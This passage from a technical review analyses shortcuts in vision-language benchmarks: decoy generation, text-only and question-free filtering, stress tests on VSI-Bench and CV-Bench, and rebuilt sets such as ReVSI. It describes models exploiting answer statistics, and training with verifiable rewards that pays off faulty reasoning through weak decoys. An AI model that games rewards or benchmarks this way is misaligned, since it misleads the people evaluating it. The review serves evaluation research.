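| AutoConverter without steps 4 and 5 | 4.28 | 37.8% |
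| AutoConverter | 4.69 | 40.7% |

AutoConverter's decoys were 5.3 points harder than those from a single prompt, but only 1.1 points harder than the human-written ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B scored slightly higher with AutoConverter's decoys than with the originals. These results suggest that the system can produce decoys about as hard as those in exam questions with much less human work.

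In the third row, which omits the last two steps, accuracy was 2.9 points lower, but the evaluator rated the questions as less likely to have a single correct answer. Some of the extra difficulty therefore came from decoys that were also correct. This rating favors the full system, which rewrites its decoys until they pass the same evaluator, so the human checks are more informative.

Zhang and colleagues ran AutoConverter on 9,450 questions from 20 datasets to build a benchmark called VMCBench. Six doctoral students checked 2,400 of the converted questions, including every one rated below 5. They accepted 95% of the questions rated 5, 84% of those rated 4, 63% of those rated 3 and 51% of those rated 1 or 2. They attributed 59% of the errors to wrong answers in the original datasets. Removing the faulty questions left 9,018. But the students had checked only 1,101 of the 8,151 questions rated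 5. If 5% of the unchecked ones are also faulty, about 350 bad questions remain, or 4% of the benchmark.

None of these figures measures whether a model could find the answer without the image. Low accuracy with the image means that the decoys are attractive, but GPT-4o wrote all of them, while the correct answers come from the original datasets. Perez and colleagues showed with surgical questions that a model can learn to recognize machine-written decoys from their text.

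### Decoys from mistakes that models made

AutoConverter's decoys are guesses about how someone might go wrong, whereas Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected real mistakes for *OMNIVCBENCH*. The benchmark has 6,077 questions about figures from cell-biology papers, each in an open version and a six-option multiple-choice version (chance level 16.7%).

To find decoys, Li and colleagues had several models answer each open question 12 times with the figure in view. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 against the source paper, and those scoring 2 or less became candidate decoys. The researchers preferred mistakes that several models had made. A model then rewrote the candidates to match the correct answer in grammar, detail and length, and a reviewer model chose five that were wrong, relevant and different from each other.

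Each decoy responds to the question because it began as an attempt to answer it, and it is likely to fit the figure because the model that wrote it was given the figure. This addresses both the question-only and image-only shortcuts, for which Chao and colleagues needed two kinds of decoys. Models also wrote the correct answers, so differences between human and model writing can't reveal which option is correct.

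The length rule may have left a shortcut, though. Li and colleagues allowed each decoy to be up to 25% longer than the correct answer but at most 5% shorter. If decoy lengths were spread evenly over that range, all five decoys would be longer than the correct answer 40% of the time, and a model could score 40% by always picking the shortest option. The real lengths may be distributed differently, and an answer-only test would show whether the shortcut exists.

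A collected mistake can also turn out to be right, if the judge marked down a valid answer. After the automatic checks, three cell biologists independently reviewed the 7,923 candidates, and Li and colleagues kept only the 6,077 that all three approved. The decoys also come from the mistakes of particular models, so a later model that no longer makes those mistakes may easily reject them.

### Faulty questions and filters tied to their models

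Filtering with blind models tends to concentrate faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a knowledgeable model will usually disagree with it, so the question appears impossible to answer blind and passes the filter. If 5% of the 22,401 questions in MMStar's pool had wrong keys and all of them passed, they would make up nearly 10% of the 11,607 that remained. Experts reviewed MMStar and MMMU-Pro by hand partly to catch such cases.

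*DatBench* suggests that many flawed questions remain in MMMU-Pro. DatologyAI ran 27 vision-language models with 1 to 10 billion parameters on the benchmark, and all of them failed the same 855 of its 1,730 questions. GPT-5.2 then examined these questions with their images and official answers, and flagged 420 of them (24.3% of the benchmark) as ambiguous, wrongly labeled or too low in resolution. The share was 4.2% for AI2D and 2.5% for MMBench.

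The true share of faulty questions could be higher or lower. DatologyAI told GPT-5.2 to reject a question whenever it was in doubt, and acknowledges that it may have mistaken specialized reasoning for errors. It also did not examine the questions that at least one model got right. The figures don't separate faults introduced by the added decoys from those already in MMMU. Still, if even half of the flagged questions are faulty, small differences between the best models on MMMU-Pro mean little.

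DatologyAI also filtered its benchmarks for questions that models can answer without the image, and the results depend heavily on the cutoff. For MMBench and MMMU-Pro, it discarded a question if more than six of the 27 models answered it correctly without the image. On a four-option question, 27 random guessers would average 6.75 correct answers, so the rule would discard 53% of the four-option questions that no model can answer without the image. It would discard only 1.5% of such questions with ten options. For open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, DatologyAI discarded any question that even one model answered correctly without the image. *DatBench* uses this stricter rule when it reports that models can answer more than 70% of VQA-v2 without the images. The figure counts questions that at least one of the 27 models got right, and any single model would answer far fewer.

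The results of filtering also depend on which models did the filtering. *DatBench* warns that its selection of questions will probably change for larger models, since all of its 27 models were small. MMMU-Pro used four text-only models from 2024, and a newer model may know the answers to questions they got wrong. Its designers acknowledge that subtle statistical shortcuts may also remain. A low blind score in 2024 therefore doesn't guarantee a low score for later models, and testers have to measure it again.

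Some questions make no sense without their options, so removing the options to avoid decoys doesn't always work. DatologyAI kept the options in MMBench because many of its questions don't specify what kind of answer is expected. In MME-RealWorld, a benchmark of high-resolution photographs, some questions ask for the number of objects in a crowded scene. The options let a model answer by telling tens from hundreds, but an open question would require an exact count that even people could not agree on.

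### Weak decoys as training rewards

Weak decoys are a bigger problem when developers use multiple-choice questions for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward whenever it picks the target, even if its reasoning is faulty. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied this with text-only questions in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*. In their formula, faulty reasoning earns a reward with probability (1 − λ)*s* + λ/*n*, where *n* is the number of options, λ is the share of pure guessing and *s* is the model's tendency to prefer the target for other reasons, such as obviously wrong decoys. With invented values of λ = 0.2 and *s* = 0.5, going from four options to ten lowers this probability only from 45% to 42%, while better decoys that reduce *s* to 0.2 lower it to 18% with ten options. Guo and colleagues also trained two small language models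 on two-option versions of MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and tested them with ten options. When the single decoy was the wrong answer that the model itself chose least often, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4% and Qwen2-7B 39.9%. With a random decoy they scored 52.4% and 46.7%, and with the most tempting decoy 53.2% and 47.0%. Weak decoys thus lowered scores by 3 to 7 points compared with random ones, and the strongest decoys were hardly better than random ones. Training with ten options raised the scores to 58.6% and 50.1%, which Guo and colleagues attribute mainly to the match with the number of options in the test. They also had models rewrite the decoys of medical training questions to remove easy eliminations, which raised average accuracy on four medical benchmarks by about 3 points for both models.

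## Choosing the right option from the image without the question

Chao and colleagues measured the image-only shortcut on Visual7W in 2017. Text-only filters like those behind MMStar and MMMU-Pro cannot detect it. *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Zhang, Li and Fernando, 2025) found the same flaw in six newer benchmarks and named it easy-options bias.

The railway photograph from the start shows how this shortcut arises. Suppose the question is "What is lying on the seat of the bench?", the target is "an umbrella" and the decoys are "a newspaper", "a lunch box" and "a sleeping cat". Any of these could be on a bench, so a text-only model can do little better than guess. But only the umbrella is in the photograph, so a model that lists the visible objects can pick it without working out what is on the seat.

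### Scores with and without the question

Zhang, Li and Fernando tested five small open models (Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes, MiniCPM-V 2.6, ViLA-3B and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny). They used three still-image benchmarks (MMStar, RealWorldQA and SEED-Bench) and three video benchmarks (NExT-QA, STAR and Video-MME). Average accuracy across all models and benchmarks was 61.11% with the full input and 51.57% without the question. If chance averages between 20% and 25%, the models kept roughly three quarters of their above-chance accuracy without the question.

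The paper's claim that the bias affects over 80% of questions is much weaker than it sounds, because the paper counts a question as biased if at least one of the five models answers it correctly without seeing it. Five models guessing at random, independently of each other, would meet that standard on 67% of five-option questions (1 − 0.8⁵) and 76% of four-option ones. The paper's figure for MMStar is 78.60%.

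A stricter count includes only the questions that all five models answered correctly. These made up 13.66% of MMStar, 27.17% of NExT-QA and 35.38% of SEED-Bench. Five independent guessers would all be right on at most 0.1% of four-option questions. Models often make similar choices, so independent guessing is an imperfect comparison, but luck is unlikely to explain shares this large.

### Measuring how well each option fits the picture

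To find the cause, Zhang, Li and Fernando used CLIP, which scores how well a text fits a picture. It has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on pictures and their captions brings the embeddings of matching pairs close together. The similarity of a picture and a phrase is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

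The experiment compares the picture with each option and picks the most similar one. CLIP never receives the question. With invented similarities, two versions of the railway item would look like this:

| Decoys absent from the photograph | Similarity | Decoys present in the photograph | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **an umbrella (target)** | 0.27 | **an umbrella (target)** | 0.27 |
| a newspaper | 0.19 | a bicycle | 0.29 |
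| a lunch box | 0.20 | a suitcase | 0.26 |
| a sleeping cat | 0.16 | a guitar | 0.28 |

The rule finds the target in the first version and fails in the second, where the bicycle is slightly more similar to the photograph.

On the real benchmarks, the rule was right 42.1% of the time on average. Its margin over chance was about half that of the five models with the full input. The targets clearly had an advantage in fitting the picture, but a decoy was the closest match on more than half of the questions, so Zhang, Li and Fernando's conclusion that the targets "consistently" fit better is too strong.

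Without the question, the vision-language models scored another 9.5 points above CLIP. They may recognize what is in the image better than CLIP does, or they may guess the question from the options. Zhang, Li and Fernando list the second, which they call "question redundancy", as one suspected cause, but did not test it.

### Writing decoys that fit the picture

Their remedy, GroundAttack, keeps the picture, question and target and replaces only the decoys. It works in three steps:

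1. Qwen2.5-VL-7B describes the picture in detail, including its objects, their positions and any actions. For a video, it describes eight frames.
2. The language model DeepSeek-V3 reads the description, the question and the target, and writes 128 wrong options. Its instructions require each one to describe something that is really in the picture but does not answer the question.
3. A program sorts the 128 options into four groups by meaning. From each group it takes the option most similar to the picture according to SigLIP, a model much like CLIP.

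Each question ends up with five options, so chance accuracy is 20%. Zhang, Li and Fernando rebuilt NExT-QA and MMStar this way for $8.75 in DeepSeek fees. Each cell below gives percent accuracy without the question, then with it.

| Model | NExT-QA, original | NExT-QA, rebuilt | MMStar, original | MMStar, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 20 | 20 | 24.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.3 → 79.6 | 25.6 → 50.4 | 40.0 → 62.5 | 33.1 → 51.8 |
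| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.9 → 77.9 | 29.8 → 49.9 | 42.4 → 54.3 | 32.5 → 47.6 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 59.5 → 76.6 | 28.1 → 48.4 | 47.0 → 56.3 | 31.1 → 48.3 |
| ViLA-3B | 50.4 → 61.9 | 28.6 → 37.9 | 39.6 → 40.5 | 25.4 → 29.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 52.1 → 59.6 | 18.4 → 25.8 | 42.5 → 49.3 | 21.7 → 30.6 |
| Average | 57.3 → 71.1 | 26.1 → 42.5 | 42.3 → 52.6 | 28.7 → 41.6 |

The original NExT-QA drew its decoys at random from similar questions, and people then checked them. Chao and colleagues had already found that using only similar-question decoys brings back the image-only shortcut, so the high scores in the first column are expected. Without the question, models kept on average 73% of their chance-corrected accuracy on the original NExT-QA and 27% on the rebuilt one. On MMStar, the share fell only from 63% to 40%. Zhang, Li and Fernando describe the rebuilt scores as close to random guessing, which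 fits NExT-QA better than MMStar.

Most of the improvement came from the third step. When the program drew four of the 128 candidates at random, average accuracy with the question was 56.2% on NExT-QA and 52.6% on MMStar. The MMStar figure was no lower than with the original decoys. Choosing candidates by similarity to the picture lowered both averages to about 42%. Sorting the candidates into groups first made the decoys more varied but barely changed the difficulty.

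DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's 18.4% on the rebuilt NExT-QA is almost three standard errors below chance if the test covered all 4,996 validation questions. The selection may have gone too far for that model, producing decoys that fit the video slightly better than the target does. The bicycle in the invented table has the same effect. A model that learned this pattern could exploit it by rejecting the closest match.

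The repaired benchmarks may also contain questions with more than one right answer, because a decoy that describes something happening in the video is more likely to be true than one from another scene. In the sample item that Zhang, Li and Fernando gave DeepSeek as a guide, the question asks what a white dog does after going to a cushion. The correct answer is that it smells a black dog, and the wrong options include walking towards the black dog and watching it. A dog that smells another dog has probably done both. The researchers had no people answer the rebuilt questions, so nobody knows how much of the 28.6-point drop with full input on NExT-QA comes from such decoys. Under the simple model of guessing, the extra option alone would account for about three of the 11 points lost on MMStar.

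People wrote the correct answers in NExT-QA, and a language model wrote the new wrong options. Perez and colleagues' surgical questions had a similar split, and a model trained on their text learned to exploit it. The near-chance scores in the table come from models that were not trained this way on the rebuilt items.

### Why filters without the image miss the flaw

The original MMStar is a good test of text-only filtering because all of its questions passed such a filter, and even the best text-only model then scored barely above chance. But the five vision-language models, given the image without the question, averaged 42.3%, almost 18 points above chance. Adding the question raised ViLA-3B's accuracy by less than one point.

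The filter could not have detected this image-only shortcut. Two copies of the umbrella question could have the same four options, "an umbrella", "a bicycle", "a guitar" and "a suitcase", but different photographs, the first showing all four objects and the second showing only the umbrella. Only the second copy has the shortcut, but a text-only model receives the same input for both and will give the same answers. Lowering the filter's threshold or adding more text-only models would not help it tell the two copies apart.

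The shortcut was also very uneven across MMStar's six skills. These are Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on the original questions, in percent, with 250 questions per skill:

| Skill | Image and options | Image, question and options |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | 64.8 | 72.4 |
| Fine-grained perception | 36.0 | 60.0 |
| Reasoning about objects | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Logical reasoning | 40.4 | 67.2 |
| Science and technology | 14.4 | 43.6 |
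| Mathematics | 33.2 | 62.4 |

Coarse perception covers the overall content of a picture, and adding the question raised the score there by only 7.6 points. On science questions, by contrast, the model scored 14.4% without the question. That is well below chance, so either the decoys fitted those pictures better than the targets did or the model often failed to give a usable answer.

Benchmark designers still filter for shortcuts that ignore the image, but not for those that ignore the question. *MMGist* (2026) pooled questions from 18 benchmarks and removed 40.7% of them because five models answered them too accurately without the image. For most questions, the limit was an average accuracy of 50%. *MMGist* also drops questions that 12 models answer with over 90% accuracy when they have the image. That probably removes some items with an image-only shortcut, but it also removes fair questions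 that are just easy. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) cleans 43 benchmarks with a text-only filter inspired by MMStar's and another that removes items every model gets right.

*Video-Index* attacks 115 video benchmarks at five levels, from the options alone up to shuffled frames, but none of its attacks uses the video and options without the question. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes that condition in an audit of six medical datasets.

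### A routine question-free test in PoVisLE

In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) built PoVisLE, a benchmark of Polish language and culture, from 1,117 images and 2,366 handwritten questions. Of the questions, 855 are multiple-choice with two to eight options, and the rest are yes-or-no or open-ended.

While writing the benchmark, Kołos and colleagues gave 11 models the image and options of each multiple-choice question, without the question itself, and flagged questions with a success rate above roughly 60%. Annotators then wrote better decoys, added options, or made the question open-ended. The researchers repeated the test on the finished benchmark with six model configurations.

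The final scores are stricter than ordinary accuracy because a model must pick the target in every rotation of the options. Random guessing therefore scores only 0.38%. The table gives results, in percent, on the 643 multiple-choice questions in the test set. The last column is the chance-corrected share of its score that the model kept without the question.

| Model | All inputs | Without the image | Without the question | Share kept without the question |
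|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 65.94 | 29.08 | 55.99 | 85 |
| Gemma-4-31B, thinking | 64.07 | 24.11 | 51.79 | 81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.52 | 23.95 | 47.74 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.28 | 4.35 | 53.03 | 86 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.45 | 11.82 | 39.50 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.26 | 18.97 | 39.97 | 88 |

Removing the image greatly lowered every model's score, but removing the question lowered scores by only 5 to 17 points. A benchmark checked only by removing the image would have looked sound. The earlier revisions evidently did not solve the problem, partly because the 60% limit still allows any question that half the models can answer from the image and options alone.

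Kołos and colleagues state that their tests confirm that models cannot solve the benchmark from the text or from flaws in the options alone. Their overall averages fall steeply without the question, from 71.45% to 35.84% for the best model. But those averages give equal weight to open-ended questions, which nobody can answer without the question, and yes-or-no questions, where a model can then only guess. Only the multiple-choice scores can show whether the options are too easy, and Kołos and colleagues acknowledge that the image and options are often enough to answer those questions. They suggest that the correct options may suit the images better than the decoys do, or that some decoys may be less plausible than others.

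### When success without the question is harmless

Some of these successes may still require the skill the question is meant to test. One of Kołos and colleagues' sample questions, which is open-ended, asks for the name of the king on a banknote. Suppose it came with the names of four Polish kings as options. Anyone who saw the banknote and the names could infer the question, so the item would be biased by Zhang, Li and Fernando's definition. But a model would have to recognize the king with or without the question.

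A model can choose the right option without the question when the image has one clear subject and every option answers the obvious question about it. People may have done the same on some items in Visual7W, where they scored 75.3% without the question. Such items are fair tests of recognition, but they don't test whether a model uses the question.

The umbrella question is different because it asks about position, but a model can answer it by listing objects, without using the skill the question is supposed to test. A high image-only score does not distinguish the two cases. Neither does CLIP, which could match the king's name to his portrait as easily as the umbrella to the photograph.

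One way to tell whether image-only success is harmless is to write a second question that has a different answer but uses the same picture and options. For example, if the options are "an umbrella", "a bicycle", "a guitar" and "a suitcase", the two questions could be "What is lying on the seat?" and "What is leaning against the bench?" A model that always gives the same answer to the same picture and options can get only one of them right. If nobody can write a sensible second question because there is nothing else in the picture to ask about, the image-only success on the first was probably harmless.

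## Learning the patterns of VSI-Bench and CV-Bench from their text

A text-only filter can also miss shortcuts that need no image, because a model that has not been trained on a benchmark does not know its patterns. Counting how often each phrase had been correct worked on Visual7W only because that benchmark has a training set. Most current benchmarks have none, so Brown and colleagues train a text-only model on the test questions. They first posted the method in November 2025 and have since revised the paper and many of its numbers.

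Their main example is VSI-Bench, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Thinking in Space* to test whether models can remember a room and reason about its layout. It is built from 288 videos of real indoor spaces. For seven of the eight tasks, a program filled in templates to produce questions such as "How many cabinets are in this room?"

Four of the tasks ask for a number: how many objects of a kind there are, how big an object is, how far apart two objects are, or how big the room is. These tasks make up 2,640 of the 5,130 questions and have no options, so bad decoys can't explain any shortcut in them. In some of the multiple-choice tasks, the template fixes the options, for instance "left", "right" or "back", so better decoys would not help there either.

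*Cambrian-1* (2024) introduced CV-Bench, which has 2,638 multiple-choice questions about single images. A program also generated these questions, and people then checked them. The questions ask how many objects there are, where one object is relative to another, and which of two objects is closer to the camera or to a third object.

### Prior knowledge and answer statistics

Brown and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shortcut that work without the image. A knowledge shortcut relies on what a language model learned before any exposure to the benchmark. For example, most refrigerators are 150 to 180 cm tall, so a model can estimate a refrigerator's height without the image. A statistical shortcut relies on regularities in the benchmark's own questions and answers. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, a split that would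 almost never occur by chance if books were equally likely to be closer or farther.

Counting questions in VSI-Bench have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues left out objects that appear only once in a room, so the lowest possible answer is 2. That is also the correct answer to 53% of the counting questions, according to *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of the benchmark.

Always answering "2" scores 62.1%, more than the 53% of questions it gets exactly right, because VSI-Bench gives partial credit for numbers. It compares the relative error with ten limits, from 50% down to 5%, and gives a tenth of a point for each limit the error is under. Answering 2 when there are three cabinets is an error of 33%, which is under four of the limits and scores 0.4, while answering 2 when there are four scores nothing. About 23% of the correct answers must therefore be 3 (53 + 0.4 × 23 ≈ 62).

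Some patterns can be learned either from general knowledge or from the benchmark's other questions. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so anyone who answers "90 cm" will usually be within 5% and earn full marks. Brown and colleagues count both sources as shortcuts because they define a shortcut by whether it makes the image unnecessary in a test of vision.

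### Training on four fifths of the test

Their Test-set Stress-Test measures how much a model can learn from the text of a benchmark:

1. Split the test questions into five parts.
2. Train a text-only language model on four of the parts, using the questions, any options and the correct answers, but no images or videos.
3. Have the trained model answer the fifth part.
4. Start again from the untrained model and hold out a different part, until every part has been held out once.

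Each question gets an answer from a model that did not train on it. For example, about 51 of the 64 questions about books would be in the training parts, enough for a model to learn that books are usually closer and apply this to the other 13.

The method gives every question a bias score, *s*(*x*). For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the trained model assigns to the correct option when the question is held out of training. The gain, Δ*s*(*x*), is this score minus the untrained model's score on the same question. A high score can come from either kind of shortcut, but the gain mainly reflects what the model learned from the other test questions.

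Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B as the text-only model. The average gains, in points, were:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Mostly from templates | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | From templates | 13.1 |
| MMStar | From six benchmarks, after filtering with text-only models | 5.4 |
| MMMU | College-level, in 30 subjects | −0.7 |

The first version of the paper reported gains of 31.4 points on VSI-Bench, 33.3 on CV-Bench and 8.6 on MMMU. The revised version's results differ, probably in part because it compares the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. On MMMU, accuracy still rose by 5.4 points in the revised version, but the average probability did not.

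A second version of the test replaces the language model with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It runs on an ordinary processor, and researchers can see which clues it used, but they have to design the clues by hand. On VSI-Bench's object-size questions, the forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer. It relied almost entirely on one clue, the average size of that kind of object in the training parts.

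Hand-designed clues can leak the answer. For CV-Bench, the list of possible clues includes how often the held-out question's correct answer appears in the training parts, which nobody can compute without knowing that answer. The revised version leaves such clues out of its reported scores.

### What an ordinary blind test misses

Before training, the text-only model did about equally badly on MMStar and on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. VSI-Bench had far more patterns to learn than MMStar, but this became clear only after training, which raised the model's VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points.

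About three of the 13.6 points gained on VSI-Bench only brought the model up to chance. Guessing would be right on about 29% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, because many of its direction questions have only two or three options. The untrained model scored below that. The trained model still ended about 10 points above chance on VSI-Bench and 5 on MMStar.

MMMU has the opposite weakness. GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its questions without the images, against a chance level of about 22%, yet the text-only model learned almost nothing from training on the other test questions. The high blind score therefore comes mostly from knowledge the model already had. MMMU would pass the stress test if designers looked only at the gain from this training, just as VSI-Bench passed an ordinary blind test.

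Yang and colleagues had run that blind test when they introduced VSI-Bench. GPT-4o scored 14.5% without the video and 34.0% with it, and blind models generally scored below a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each task. The researchers concluded that the video was essential, but the baseline also averages 34.0%, the same as GPT-4o with the video. The blind models scored lower because they had no information about which answers were common. LongVILA-8B happened to favor the answer "2" and scored 47.5% on the counting questions without the video.

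### Training on similar questions

The stress test shows what a model could learn from the test questions, which developers are not supposed to train on. To find out whether the same patterns appear outside the test set, Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's procedure, using videos from the training portions of the same three collections of room scans. They then trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a vision-language model, on these questions and videos and tested it on VSI-Bench.

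| LLaVA-Video-7B | With the video | Without the video | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Change | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

Training improved the model almost as much without the video as with it. A developer who saw only the 20.4-point rise would probably credit better spatial reasoning. Since the new questions came from different rooms, the model must have learned patterns that the template procedure produces in any set of rooms.

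The scores do not show that 18.8 of the 20.4 points came from shortcuts, because a model that learned to use the video better could answer many of the same questions correctly. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that gains from shortcuts and gains from better use of the video can be largely separate.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about short clips of people handling objects. Before training, they removed every question that the model answered correctly without the video in all three attempts. Training raised accuracy from 49.1% to 89.6% with the video and from 19.3% to 49.8% without it. The filter pushed the initial score without the video below chance, so a small part of that gain may be a return to chance, but the final score is far above chance. Removing the questions that a model can already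 answer without the video evidently does not remove the patterns that it can learn.

Shin and colleagues then changed the training. They recorded the model's internal activity while it read questions without videos and found the main directions of that activity at each layer. After every training step, they removed the part of the update that lay along those directions. The model gained almost as much accuracy with the video as under ordinary training, while its blind score rose much less. So most of the improvement on those questions did not depend on the text patterns.

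Ordinary training did cause harm on a different benchmark, Perception Test. Accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1%, while blind accuracy rose from 21.3% to 38.3%. The model's reliance on text had carried over to questions where it did not help.

For VSI-Bench, *ReVSI* offers more direct evidence that trained models disregard the video. It took 997 counting questions and removed every frame that showed the object to be counted, so the correct answer was always 0. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 55.8% of these correctly. VST-7B-SFT and SpaceR-7B, two versions of that model trained further on spatial questions, answered 1.1% and 8.1% correctly. With a completely black video, the original model was right 99.8% of the time and the two trained ones 0.4% and 14.6%. Most such models train on data generated in the same way as VSI-Bench, where 0 is never the answer, so they may have learned to rule out 0 from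 the pattern of answers, whatever the video shows.

### Removing questions in small batches

The bias scores show which questions to remove or rewrite. Brown and colleagues propose a procedure called Iterative Bias Pruning:

1. Run the stress test and score every question.
2. Remove a small batch of the questions with the highest scores.
3. Run the stress test again on the questions that remain.
4. Stop after removing a set number of questions, or when no remaining question scores above a set limit.

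The questions about books show why the scores have to be recomputed. Deleting all 60 questions in which books are closer would leave only the four in which they are farther, and a model could learn to answer that books are farther. After a few small batches of deletions, the two outcomes are closer to balance and the scores of the remaining questions fall.

Filtering with repeatedly retrained classifiers comes from text benchmarks. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset and drops the questions whose answers they predict too easily. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) later applied it to ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and compared the 40% of images that AFLite kept with a random 40%.

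Brown and colleagues use a similar control. Deleting questions at random also changes the vision-blind gap, so a wider gap counts as an improvement only if it exceeds what random deletion produces. On MMMU, removing the 100 questions with the largest gains, out of 900, widened LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap from 6.7 points to 7.5. This was within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 points produced by 1,000 random deletions of the same size.

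On VSI-Bench, the automatic procedure helped only when it removed a large share of the questions. The trained LLaVA-Video-7B began with a gap of 12.4 points. Removing 1,000 questions lowered the average bias score but did not change the gap. Removing 54% of the questions, with separate limits for each question type, widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, while random removal at the same rates gave gaps of 12.2 to 12.4 points.

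Which questions look suspicious also depends on the model that scores them. Only 68 of the language model's 200 most suspicious questions were among the random forest's top 1,000, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B changed about 40% of the top 1,000. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

### VSI-Bench-Debiased

The version that other researchers now use, VSI-Bench-Debiased, is an earlier pilot that Brown and colleagues made by filtering each type of question by hand, not with the automatic procedure. *ReTAC* (2026), which uses the set to test a method for spatial questions about video, also describes the filtering as manual and specific to each question type.

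The hand-filtered set did better than the automatic ones. On it, the trained LLaVA-Video-7B's accuracy fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it, so the gap between the two widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. Randomly removing the same number of questions left the gap at 12.4, with a standard deviation of 0.6 over ten attempts. Randomly removing questions of each type at the same rate as the hand filter also left it at 12.4, so the wider gap doesn't come simply from a different mix of question types.

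The benefit was largest for models trained on questions like those in VSI-Bench, such as *Cambrian-S* (2025), a family of models for spatial questions about video. The scores below are percentages with and without the video.

| Model | Original | Gap | Debiased | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S (pre-release) | 66.1 / 46.9 | 19.2 | 58.3 / 32.3 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, trained | 57.1 / 44.7 | 12.4 | 48.7 / 32.0 | 16.7 |
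| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 / 32.5 | 11.1 | 41.5 / 28.2 | 13.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 44.0 / 31.6 | 12.4 | 37.5 / 24.2 | 13.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.9 / 27.0 | 9.0 | 29.6 / 21.2 | 8.5 |

This is expected if the filter removed mainly statistical shortcuts, since a model that never learned the patterns has no advantage from them to lose. But many patterns remain. Training on the 10,000 similar questions still raised LLaVA-Video-7B's blind score on the debiased set by 11.7 points, two thirds of its 17.4-point gain with the video.

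The filter removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, and it removed them very unevenly:

| Question type | Options | Original | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | None (number) | 953 | 353 | 63.0% |
| Absolute distance | None (number) | 834 | 434 | 48.0% |
| Object counting | None (number) | 565 | 251 | 55.6% |
| Room size | None (number) | 288 | 200 | 30.6% |
| Relative distance | 4 | 710 | 310 | 56.3% |
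| Appearance order | 4 | 618 | 318 | 48.5% |
| Relative direction, easy | 2 | 217 | 212 | 2.3% |
| Relative direction, medium | 3 | 378 | 54 | 85.7% |
| Relative direction, hard | 4 | 373 | 116 | 68.9% |
| Route planning | Varies | 194 | 114 | 41.2% |

Filtering changed the direction questions the most. Easy ones, which ask only whether something is to the left or the right, rose from 22% to 55% of the group. If every question counts equally, the chance level for the whole group rises from 34% to 40%. Only 54 medium questions remain, so a score near 50% on them has a standard error of almost 7 points.

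Scores on the two sets are also hard to compare across papers because not everyone averages them the same way. Brown and colleagues average over questions, while *ReTAC* averages the eight task scores, which gives the 114 route-planning questions as much weight as the 434 about absolute distance.

A small drop in score on the debiased set does not by itself prove spatial understanding, though developers often treat it as proof. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) does so for two models that scored 62.7% and 63.3% on the original set and 6.3 points lower on the debiased set. The pre-release Cambrian-S lost a similar 7.8 points with the video, but its blind score shows that it had relied on text patterns much more than that drop suggests. Blind scores for the same model on both sets would be far more informative and take little compute.

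### Writing new questions instead

*ReVSI* replaces VSI-Bench's questions with new ones that have more varied answers. Its designers annotated 381 scenes again by hand, partly because many of the original answers were wrong. They added counting questions whose answer is 1 and others that ask for the total of two kinds of object. They also dropped objects of nearly fixed size, such as toilets and beds, and asked for the farthest object as well as the nearest.

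The new answers are harder to exploit, though not on every task. Always giving the most common answer now scores 52.2% on counting, down from 62.1%, and 31.9% on relative direction, down from 47.9%. On absolute distance, the same strategy scores 40.1%, up from 32.0%, probably because the new distances are longer and the scoring rule allows larger errors in meters for longer distances.

The rebuilt benchmark, *ReVSI*, reverses some rankings. Cambrian-S-7B scored 67.5% on VSI-Bench, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 60.5%, but on *ReVSI* Cambrian-S scored 49.1% and Gemini 60.9%. On the counting task, Cambrian-S scored 48.4%, less than it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Its lead on the original benchmark must have depended heavily on features that *ReVSI* changed. Those changes include corrected answers and new templates as well as a different distribution of answers, so shortcuts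 may not explain the whole drop.

*Cambrian-P* (2026), which describes another model in the same family, similarly attributes the model's smaller gains on *ReVSI* partly to its training data, which came from the same procedure as VSI-Bench and so matched that benchmark's answers better.

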